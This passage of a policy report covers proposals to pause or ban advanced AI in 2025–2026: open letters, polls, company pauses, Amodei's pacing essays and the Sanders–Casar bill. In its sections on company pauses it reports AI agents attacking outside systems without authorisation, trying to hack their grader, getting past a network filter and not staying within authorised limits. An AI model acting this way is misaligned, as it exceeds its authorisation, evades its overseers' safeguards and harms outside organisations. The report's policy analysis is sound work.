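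The institute's list of open letters dates the statement 22 September 2025, but it was launched publicly a month later. *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak* (O'Brien, 2025) and *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’ call on AI* (Nolan, 2025) both reported it on 22 October. The institute may have settled the text on the earlier date, since its 2023 letter was also dated about a week before publication.

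More than 700 people had signed the statement by its launch, according to AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025), and the Future of Life Institute claimed over 15,000 signatures later that day. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* put the count at more than 50,000. One copy of the statement shows 71,390, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. By the summer of 2026, the institute listed 134,015, more than four times as many as it had claimed for the 2023 letter.

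The signatories were also more politically varied. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), names Steve Bannon, formerly Trump's strategist, and Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser. Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, signed, as did evangelical leaders and an adviser to the Pope on AI. Bengio, Russell, Wozniak and Harari, who had signed the 2023 letter, signed again, and Geoffrey Hinton joined them.

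### What the new demand gained and lost

A weakness of the 2023 letter was that it allowed only six months for work its organisers expected to take longer. The proposed ban has no such time limit, so it would not expire while the problem remained unsolved. It also avoids the problem of measuring other models against GPT-4. Because the ban is defined by ability, it would cover a superintelligence trained with very little compute, which a compute threshold would miss.

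The narrower target probably also made the statement easier to sign. Several signatories, including the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt and the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore, said they wanted AI tools to help cure diseases. They could support it without asking anyone to stop work on such tools.

The statement does not specify when development of a superintelligence begins. A company could train ever more capable models and claim that none was a superintelligence. If regulators waited for a test to prove otherwise, the superintelligence would already exist. MIRI's draft treaty deals with this by assuming that anyone who trains above its compute limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. MIRI presents the treaty as one way to implement the statement, but it brings back the compute threshold that the statement left out.

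The definition of superintelligence varies. The statement's introduction describes systems that could significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all cognitive tasks", while the threshold in the press release is only "most" tasks. MIRI's draft defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, criticised the statement as too vague to turn into policy. Its two conditions are indeed vague, since it does not specify how many scientists make a broad consensus, which country's public has to agree, or who decides that both conditions hold. Scientists might also be unable to agree that a superintelligence was safe without building one to test. Russell, who signed, said the statement was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. MIRI's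 researchers, by contrast, thought the halt could last decades.

The institute wanted the statement to publicize that many experts and public figures opposed a rush to superintelligence. A vague sentence can do that, and it leaves the definitions to legislation such as the Sanders–Casar bill of 2026. But people who agree with the sentence may not agree with any particular law.

### What the public thinks

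Polls show majority support for slowing AI development, but its size depends on the question. PauseAI puts American support for a pause at 64 to 69 per cent. The higher figure matches a YouGov poll of about 20,000 US adults in April 2023. YouGov told respondents that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause because of "profound risks to society and humanity", then asked them whether they supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development.

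The same month, the research group Rethink Priorities surveyed about 2,400 US adults using a more neutral description. It found 51 per cent in favour of a pause and 25 per cent against, while about a fifth chose a neutral answer. The samples also differed, so wording may not explain the whole 18-point gap. But people who know little about a subject may well follow the experts mentioned in the question, and a neutral option gives them an alternative to agreeing.

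The Future of Life Institute commissioned a survey of about 2,000 US adults shortly before it launched the statement. According to its press release, 64 per cent thought superintelligence should not be developed until scientists agreed it was safe and controllable. A reader's summary posted below *Statement on Superintelligence* (plex, 2025) refers instead to "superhuman AI" that has been "proven" safe, which is a stricter test than scientific agreement. The 64 per cent also includes people who thought nobody should ever develop superintelligence, a position that goes further than the statement.

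Few people would want a dangerous technology before it was safe, so the question is easy to agree with. Support might be lower if respondents also had to consider that waiting could delay new medicines or that other countries might continue development. In the same survey, 73 per cent wanted robust regulation. At least 37 per cent therefore favoured both regulation and waiting, but the others who wanted regulation may have been willing to let development continue under it.

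Only 5 per cent supported the status quo, which the summary describes as "fast, unregulated development". Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He counted everyone who did not choose that option as an opponent of the race, including anyone with no opinion.

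## Company pauses and calls by AI leaders to slow down, 2026

Open letters and polls cannot force a company to stop, but one leading developer had promised in 2023 to stop on its own under certain conditions.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023, about when the six-month pause proposed in the open letter would have ended, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy defined levels of dangerous ability and the safeguards that a model at each level would need. If its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, Anthropic would pause training until the safeguards were adequate. The pause would depend on test results instead of a date, but Anthropic would run the tests and interpret the results itself.

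Other developers adopted similar policies, often called if-then commitments. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, compared them to a minimum viable product, an early version that a company tries out to find its faults. He expected companies to keep revising them, and thought critics should focus more on how often they did so than on a lack of rigour. Revising the commitments this way is sensible for developing a testing procedure, but it makes them a weak guarantee, because a company can also revise its promise when keeping it becomes expensive.

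Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, dropping its promise to pause whenever safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The reasoning is the same as in the race between countries, where one that stops alone falls behind.

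The new condition could make a pause very unlikely. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If a few months is not a significant lead, the policy would hardly ever require Anthropic to stop, even if its safeguards had fallen far behind.

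Anthropic still wanted the whole industry to be able to stop. In June 2026 its co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads its research institute, wrote that AI might soon be able to build its own successors and that companies should consider slowing or pausing frontier development. Clark told CNN that he had a gas pedal but no "brake pedal" (Isidore, 2026, *Anthropic warns that AI will soon be able to improve itself*). He pointed out that hostile governments had stabilised parts of the nuclear arms race. But those governments could negotiate legally, while competing companies that agree to hold back their products may break competition law.

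### What the companies halted

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability attacked outside systems without authorisation, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) described a swarm of agents that attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the "grader" that evaluated their performance. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its own models had broken into the systems of three organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency.

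On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of the reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) that prepares its latest models for deployment. In *Path to Astra* (2026), it said it had held back its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August. OpenAI thought Astra, its newest model, might be able to carry out extremely dangerous cyberattacks. On 31 August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations. It had also paused, for several weeks, its use of the riskier simulated environments in which its models practise tasks during reinforcement learning.

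OpenAI's next pause was broader. On 20 September an agent got past a network filter during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. Inference means running a finished model, and tool use means letting it operate other software, such as a web browser. "With tool-use" could apply to all three activities or only to inference. Most newspapers reported the decision as a pause in training. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites.

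A few days later, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

Anthropic announced further measures on 30 November. It had postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if he was not satisfied with safety progress by January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Anthropic had used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and had fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Michael Parekh's *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (2026) reports that the company had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better classifiers,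 the programs that detect misuse.

| Company and date made public | What it halted | Length or condition for ending |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 18 August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for deployment | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, 18 August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Restarted on 28 August |
| Anthropic, 31 August | External cybersecurity evaluations and riskier training environments | Several weeks for the training environments |
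| OpenAI, by 25 September | Training, evaluation and inference with tool use for its most capable models | Until OpenAI is confident in additional safeguards |
| OpenAI, 28 September | October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved |
| Anthropic, 30 November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, until January |
| Anthropic, 30 November | General release of new frontier models | Until its misuse classifiers improve |
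| Anthropic, 30 November | Using each new frontier model for research on more capable ones | 14 days after training |

It is unclear whether OpenAI's September pause has ended, because OpenAI gave a condition for resuming rather than a date. Both companies continued to release frontier models during the autumn, according to *Страх от загуба на контрол* on the Bulgarian news site Actualno. OpenAI's releases do not show that it had resumed training, because it may have trained those models before the pause. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, shortly before it announced the measures above.

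These pauses were narrower than the one the Future of Life Institute asked for in 2023, and each company decided for itself what to stop and when to resume. But the pauses show that a developer can interrupt valuable work for safety reasons and stay in business, which critics of the 2023 letter had some reason to doubt.

A six-week delay also matters less when development is faster. METR, a Californian non-profit that tests AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. In November it estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, WPXI reports. METR's researchers thought much of the acceleration came from AI itself. A company that stops for six weeks and then works for six weeks at twice last year's speed makes as much progress as it would have made in 12 weeks at the old speed. Anthropic's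 delay also affected only pretraining, so other work on its models could continue.

### The employees' letter

Employees of AI companies joined the calls to slow down on 28 July with an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It asked governments to prepare to pace frontier development, which is a weaker request than asking for an immediate slowdown. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, observed in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that people had become much more alarmed as they learned about the July attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had trained models for months while they had access to what was in effect a shared message board, and it noticed this only after the attack.

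In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a paper for the Institute for Progress think tank, Fist, Khan and colleagues assessed the letter's claims. They found empirical evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but thought it less clear how much this would speed up improvements in AI's capabilities or whether it would cause severe risks. They were unsure whether the benefits of pacing outweighed the disadvantages. They still wanted governments to prepare, partly because a public backlash might otherwise lead to crude measures such as a broad ban on new data centres.

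Under their version of pacing, the government would set thresholds in advance for when automated research became dangerous. A company that crossed one would have incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. Because the company could keep working at full capacity on other things, this would cost much less than leaving a laboratory idle. But somebody would have to tell risky research from safety research, and some work, such as a method for making AI agents more reliable, could count as either.

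The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that the US government could require pacing today with little preparation. The government would start with a mandatory temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those that companies use only internally, and gradually introduce more precise rules that are harder to administer. The choice between them depends on how soon severe risks are likely. A blunt pause has large downsides if the danger is years away, but if it is months away, governments may not have time to develop good thresholds.

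### Amodei's case for slowing down

On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. In January, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he had called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He gave two reasons for changing his position. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. He also thought that a swarm like the one in July, but more capable, could do catastrophic damage. He feared that in six to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

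Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, lasting access similar to an employee's. The evaluators check whether it follows its own safety practices, report incidents and help assess its training methods as well as its finished models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would have to help, because some forms of coordination are legally difficult.
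3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. The evaluators also matter for the other two steps, because competitors are more likely to slow down if an independent party can confirm that Anthropic has. Amodei took the idea for the evaluators from banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks. He wanted companies to start agreeing on standards while legislators worked on a law, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

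He still thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023. The models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by "performing experiments on bacteria". By 2026, he wrote, researchers could learn a great deal from the models. He argued that if slowing down gave them an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of ability, they could greatly reduce the danger.

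This is a version of the argument for a late pause. The incidents of 2026 strengthen it, because researchers now have real cases of agents attacking systems without authorisation, which they lacked in 2023. But it is not a reason to slow down rather than stop, since researchers could also study current models during a halt. Anthropic's six-week delay is also far shorter than a year or two.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei rejected a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes developers can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

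In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz pointed out that the worry about authoritarian states applies if the United States or Anthropic pauses alone. He wanted Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. If Amodei would still oppose it, his case against pausing rests on the benefits of AI and his confidence that it can be safe. Mowshowitz found no explanation of that confidence, or of how Amodei would find out if he was wrong. The promise to stop is therefore even harder to check than the one Anthropic dropped in February, which at least referred to defined levels of danger.

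### His five rules for a law

The second essay outlines a law that would apply only to frontier companies. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes its five rules:

1. **Risk assessment.** Companies would assess alignment, monitoring and security every time they started to train a frontier model or use it internally, as well as before releasing it. They would have to report serious incidents.
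2. **Testing.** Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Regulators could block a model's release, training or internal use.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to give outside evaluators the access that Anthropic had offered voluntarily.
4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to develop its successors. It could use the model for safety work in the meantime, and a qualified agency could lengthen the wait.
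5. **Safety thresholds.** Regulators would block the training or deployment of models above certain levels of ability unless safety had improved correspondingly.

The rules on internal use close a gap in laws that apply only when a company releases a model. The July attack, for example, came from agents that were being tested.

Amodei prefers thresholds based on what a model can do over limits on computing power, which become less effective as algorithms improve. But to block training in time, a regulator would have to predict the model's abilities before training starts or test it at intervals during the run.

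The second essay gives no values for the thresholds and leaves a qualified agency to set them, such as the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. That centre, formerly CAISI, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It has no permanent leader, has stopped publishing its research and receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Two former officials told the AP that CAISSI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The power to block a model would have little effect unless Congress gave the centre much more money and independence.

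The waiting period is the most original of the five rules. It would delay a company by less than its full length, because researchers could continue to use the previous model. Suppose the new model would make their work *s* times as fast. In a wait of *w* days, they complete what would have taken *w*/*s* days with the new model, so the wait costs them:

*w* − *w*/*s* days

If the new model would make research 1.5 times as fast, a 14-day wait delays progress by about five days, and a wait of 60 to 90 days delays it by 20 to 30. If it would make research ten times as fast, the 14-day wait delays progress by almost 13 days and the 90-day wait by 81. The rule therefore slows development most when self-improvement is fastest, which is what Amodei wants. A company might avoid the rule by introducing many small improvements, none of which made a model "significantly" more capable, so the agency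 would have to count them together.

### Critics who want more

The mathematician Olle Häggström called Anthropic's own 14-day wait too short to be worth much in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He supposes that six more generations of models separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the point where nobody can stop it. If no progress happened during the waits, Anthropic's waits would gain 84 days in total, and legal waits of 60 to 90 days would gain 12 to 18 months. If each model makes research 1.5 times as fast as the last, the gain falls to about 28 days for Anthropic's waits and four to six months for the legal ones.

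Häggström thinks a company that may be about to destroy the world should stop even if its competitors do not. Supporters call this view SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". The writer Scott Alexander argued against it in the autumn, and Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, criticised his argument. If one company's withdrawal has no effect on the others, it gains humanity little time and removes a relatively cautious developer from the field. The case for SURA is much stronger if a leading company could convince governments that the danger was real by closing its laboratory. Nobody has tried this, so there is little evidence either way.

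According to Common Dreams, Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, said nothing in the proposal would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating". Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project doubted that regulators could judge models case by case, because nobody knows how to reliably determine what a model might do. They feared companies would continue dangerously "with a stamp of approval". Representative Greg Casar responded to Amodei by promoting the bill to ban superintelligence that Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders had introduced.

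Mowshowitz supports most of the rules but doubts that they would have enough force. A company could write a risk report that met the legal requirements but revealed little. Anthropic and OpenAI had both promised evaluators the same access as employees, but by his account neither had fully provided it, partly to protect trade secrets. This is a serious weakness because evaluators' access is meant to make the rest of the plan verifiable. Partial access is still useful, since METR learned enough at Anthropic to publish an unflattering estimate of how fast the company was moving.

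### The other leaders and the White House

Sam Altman agreed within hours of the September essay that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators. Elon Musk, who had signed the 2023 letter, wrote that Amodei was right, according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’*. Parekh recalls that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also agreed, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia dissented. Nvidia sells chips that might go unsold in a slowdown. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested on 15 September that the industry did not need a general slowdown. He cited Meta's delay of one of its models over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported.

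Zuckerberg's position is closer to the others' than it sounds. Like Altman and Amodei, he had delayed a model for safety reasons. Of the leaders who endorsed pacing that day, only Altman promised anything specific, and agreeing that everyone should slow down doesn't constrain a company until someone proposes a pace.

The Associated Press' *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reports that President Trump resisted calls for more government oversight, which put him at odds with Amodei, Altman and Musk. He argued that strict rules could slow American progress and let China catch up, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Amodei would instead block shipments of chips and chip-making equipment to China and cut off its remote access to data centres, so that American companies would have room to be more careful.

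On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, according to NDTV Profit. Controls and audits might reveal a reason to slow down, but they do not slow development. Trump could therefore support safety measures while still rejecting a slowdown, and Huang and Zuckerberg could sign without changing their positions.

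Amodei welcomed the accord but argued that a single company could endanger the public by abandoning its voluntary commitments. He wanted Congress to make such commitments compulsory. Trump could veto such a law, and the Democrats, who won both chambers in November, will be well short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override him. According to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, they will have 56 of the 100 Senate seats, where they would need 67 votes, and at least 250 of the 435 House seats, where they would need 290.

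### Whether the calls are self-serving

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, responded to Anthropic's warning in June by accusing it of describing terrible dangers and then racing ahead. "You want the government to save us from... you," he wrote, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down*. Gary Marcus, who had signed the 2023 letter, called the proposal "cost-free". He thought Anthropic had no intention of pausing and was talking about it to impress investors before going public. The political economist Andrew Hall was more sympathetic. He thought a slowdown had become less far-fetched because several laboratories had recently moved towards more thorough reviews of their models.

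The companies could benefit from such calls. As critics of the 2023 letter had argued, an alarming warning also advertises the product. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which means the current leaders would stay ahead. Tighter export controls would also hurt Anthropic's Chinese competitors. But his proposed rules would exempt smaller companies, so they would not burden new competitors the way critics of regulation often fear.

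Amodei had answered similar accusations before 2026. He told CBS News, in *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, that people could already verify some of his warnings but would have to wait to judge others. His warnings could be true even if they are also profitable. AI agents did escape their developers' control in July, which supports him on one point but does not prove that he is right about pacing.

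Marcus's charge that the talk involved no sacrifice was stronger in June than in November. By November Anthropic had postponed its next model, paused general releases and begun moving more than 100 additional technical staff to safety and security. These measures probably involved some sacrifice, although investors did not seem worried. Anthropic had raised $81 billion in its share offering on 19 November, and its shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day Amodei announced the delay, WPXI reports. One day's trading is weak evidence, but it suggests that a six-week delay is not a great sacrifice.

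Anthropic's lobbying is harder to reconcile with Amodei's essays. In October 2026, its lobbyists promoted an industry draft that would have overridden some state AI laws. Common Dreams reports that the draft would also have let the government block dangerous models only when they threatened imminent catastrophe. A month later, Amodei wrote that federal law should set a minimum that states could exceed, and that regulators should be able to block unsafe models. Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) had warned in *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium* that AI companies might support a weak federal law that prevented states from passing stronger ones. They gave the example of Microsoft, which supported a facial recognition law in Washington state that was much weaker than the bans many campaigners wanted.

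Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a research group on AI law, agreed with much of the second essay but noted that the October draft was the only federal bill Anthropic had supported. Amodei has promised to make advocating for his five rules one of his top priorities. Bullock proposed that somebody write the strong bill the essay describes and ask Anthropic to say publicly whether it supports the bill. He predicted that the company would oppose it but said he would love to be wrong.

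## The 2026 bill in Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed stopping work on frontier models first and writing the rules afterwards. Two months later, Amodei outlined a law in his second essay under which regulators would judge such models one at a time.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI released Astra. Sanders is an independent from Vermont who sits with the Democrats, and Casar is a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence. Sanders introduced the bill in the Senate on 23 September as S. 5493, and Casar introduced it in the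 House the next day as H.R. 10538.

### The pause and what would end it

The bill would require developers to stop work on "advanced" AI systems as soon as it became law. The sponsors' section-by-section summary defines these as systems trained with 10^25 operations or more, according to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. Developers could resume work once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules.

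It is much easier to tell whether a department has issued rules than whether a model is "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", the standard in the 2023 letter. But the condition depends on whether the government is ready to regulate AI, and the department could meet it with weak rules. The president, who would nominate the department's secretary, could shorten the pause by hiring quickly and issuing lenient rules, or prolong it by leaving posts empty. "Fully staffed" is also open to argument, because large departments always have vacancies.

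Even a willing government would probably need a year or more to carry out the bill. Congress would have to fund the department, and the Senate would have to confirm its secretary. Federal agencies usually have to publish a draft of a major rule and consider public comments before issuing it. The government's existing AI testing centre, which is far smaller than the proposed department, still has no permanent leader.

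The sponsors' short summaries do not mention any limit on buying chips, so companies could meanwhile accumulate them for much larger training runs. Sanders had tried to restrict computing power that March with a separate bill, *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026), which would have stopped construction until Congress passed a law protecting the public from the dangers of AI. The Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee. If both bills had passed, companies might have argued that the September bill met this condition and ended the moratorium.

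### Which models the threshold covers

By Epoch AI's estimate, GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train, so the bill's threshold is slightly less than half the compute of a model that OpenAI finished training in 2022. Developers have since trained dozens of models at that scale or above. With 100,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, a developer would reach the threshold in about three days:

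10^25 ÷ (10^5 × 4 × 10^14) = 250,000 seconds

The threshold is therefore far below the frontier and covers models that people already use every day. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* adds that the bill would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot. The sponsors' press release and one-page summary both describe a pause on "advanced AI development", but neither mentions models already on sale.

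The most natural reading is that a company could keep running a finished model for its customers but could not train it further. That would be awkward because developers often retrain models to correct faults. If a company found that users could trick its model into helping with a cyberattack, it might need the department's permission to fix the problem, possibly before the department exists.

It is also unclear what would happen to these models after the pause. Advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment, and any company that built or sold one would need a charter. A company might have to apply for both to keep an old model on the market, unless the department exempted it.

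The threshold would also miss some models stronger than GPT-4, such as Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, since better algorithms erode any fixed limit.

### Testing the definition of superintelligence

According to Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, which republishes the press release of 23 September, the bill defines artificial superintelligence as a system that either exceeds human cognitive performance "across most domains" or is capable of destroying or disempowering humanity, which includes overthrowing the federal government. The bill would ban developing or deploying such a system, with no end date. Tom's Guide reports that the ban would also cover acquiring and distributing one.

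A system that outperforms people in mathematics, programming, law and medicine could be a superintelligence under the bill even if it is poor at negotiating and cannot run a project for more than a week. It would qualify if it outperformed people in most fields. It would not qualify under the introduction to the 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, which requires a system to outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks.

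To apply the bill's definition, someone would have to list the domains and decide which people to compare the system with. Suppose a regulator tests a system on 100 kinds of mental work, and it beats the average adult at 70 and the leading specialists at 30. It would count as a superintelligence if compared with average adults but not if compared with specialists. Today's models already do better than the average adult in many academic and professional exams, so if average adults were the comparison, the law might permanently ban systems that the sponsors intended only to pause. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* points out that computers have beaten people at specialised tasks for decades, so regulators would also have to decide how broad a system's superiority must be before the law forbids it.

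The sponsors had started with a broader definition. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the summary Sanders and Casar published on 3 September, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of domains, or that could easily be modified to do so. That would have banned a system that was as good as people at most work but no better, which is roughly what many developers mean by artificial general intelligence. The 23 September wording would allow developers to build such a system with the department's approval, unless it could also overpower humanity.

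A model trained only on biology could be able to design a virus that kills most people but be useless at law and programming, so it would not exceed people in most domains. The second condition doesn't depend on breadth, but the Associated Press and other accounts describe a system that can both plan and execute humanity's destruction. If the model needs a person to make and release the virus, a court might decide that the model could not execute the destruction. A system that could only hack computers might shut down enough hospitals and power stations to kill thousands of people, but that would not destroy humanity or overthrow the government.

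### The ban on precursors

Another part of the bill covers most of these cases. Roll Call reports that it would ban AI systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, or modify their own functions. This ban would cover the biology model even if the model needed a person's help. As for the hacking system, the department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, and the press release lists unauthorised cyberattacks among them.

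Casar also told reporters it was critical that the bill targeted recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops new AI in place of human researchers, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Targeting it could affect the leading companies more than the ban on superintelligence, because they already use their models to help build the next ones. Amodei would let a company use a new model for this work after a wait, whereas Casar wants to halt the ability itself.

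Accounts of the bill differ on how strict it is about self-modification. Roll Call describes a ban, but by Stan's account the sponsors' summary treats self-modification as a warning sign. The press release mentions removing dangerous capabilities. These descriptions would be consistent if the bill required a developer to try to remove the ability first and give up the model only if that failed.

Current models already have some of these characteristics to a degree. Chatbots sometimes lie to their users, for example, so a ban on any system capable of deceiving people would cover most chatbots on sale if officials took it literally. An AI chemistry tutor also gives some help to someone who wants to make a weapon. The department would have to decide how much deception or help was too much, and the bill's effect on existing products would depend largely on that decision.

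### Charters and approvals

After the pause, a company would need the government's permission at several points:

1. It obtains a charter from the department, which licenses the company to build or sell advanced AI, much as a bank needs a charter before it can take deposits.
2. Before developing a system, it submits a plan to the department.
3. The department monitors the system throughout its life for dangerous capabilities, with advice from a board of scientists and other experts.
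4. The company obtains final approval before it releases the system to the public.

If a system proved dangerous at any stage, the department could order the company to disconnect it from the internet, modify it or make it inoperable, Tom's Guide reports.

Monitoring during development would cover agents still being tested, like those that attacked Hugging Face. The plan a company submits is a weaker safeguard than monitoring, because the company could honestly plan a harmless system and end up with a dangerous one.

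### Penalties

The maximum prison sentence is 20 years, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. According to Tom's Guide, it would apply to certain company decision-makers, and to individuals acting on their own, who recklessly violated the law. In American criminal law, acting recklessly means knowing of a serious risk and ignoring it, so an executive who approved a forbidden training run could go to prison without intending to build a superintelligence. An ordinary engineer following instructions would probably be safe from prosecution.

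A company could lose its authorisation to operate, along with the intellectual property and other assets connected with the violation. It could also face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as forcing a company to dissolve, cancel its corporate charter and permanently stop doing business. A developer that expected superintelligence to earn trillions of dollars might treat a fine as a business expense, but it could not treat dissolution that way.

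Penalties this severe require precise definitions, because American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for ordinary people to know what it forbids. An executive accused of building a system superior "across most domains" would raise this defence. The threshold of 10^25 operations is much less open to this challenge, because a company can calculate its training compute in advance. The department could reduce the vagueness of the permanent ban by publishing tests that define more exactly what it covers.

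### Other countries

The bill would make it US policy to prevent anyone in the world from developing superintelligence. The new department would work with the State Department on international agreements, and the government would coordinate with allies and use export controls. Unlike the draft treaty by MIRI's researchers, the sponsors' summaries do not mention sabotage or military attacks on foreign data centres.

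The domestic pause would start whether or not any other country agreed to one. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, opposed a compulsory pause without an international agreement. Pausing first might persuade other governments that the United States was serious. But American negotiators could then no longer offer to pause in return for a Chinese pause, and if China refused, Congress would have to change the law to let American development resume.

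### The bill and the 2023 letter

The table compares the two proposals on the five questions that any moratorium has to answer.

| Question | Open letter, March 2023 | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What does it halt? | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Development of systems trained with 10^25 operations or more; permanently, superintelligence and systems with precursor characteristics |
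| What triggers the halt? | Nothing specific: laboratories should stop immediately | The bill becoming law |
| Whom does it bind? | All laboratories that agree, with governments to step in if they do not | Companies and individuals in the United States |
| How is compliance checked? | The pause should be "verifiable", but the letter gives no method | A federal department monitors developers, backed by criminal penalties |
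| What ends it? | At least six months, and shared safety protocols | For the pause, a staffed department with rules; for the ban on superintelligence, nothing |

The bill is much more specific about enforcement and covers a much smaller area. It is also stricter about size, since the pause would forbid even another model trained with as much compute as GPT-4.

### The sponsors' reasons

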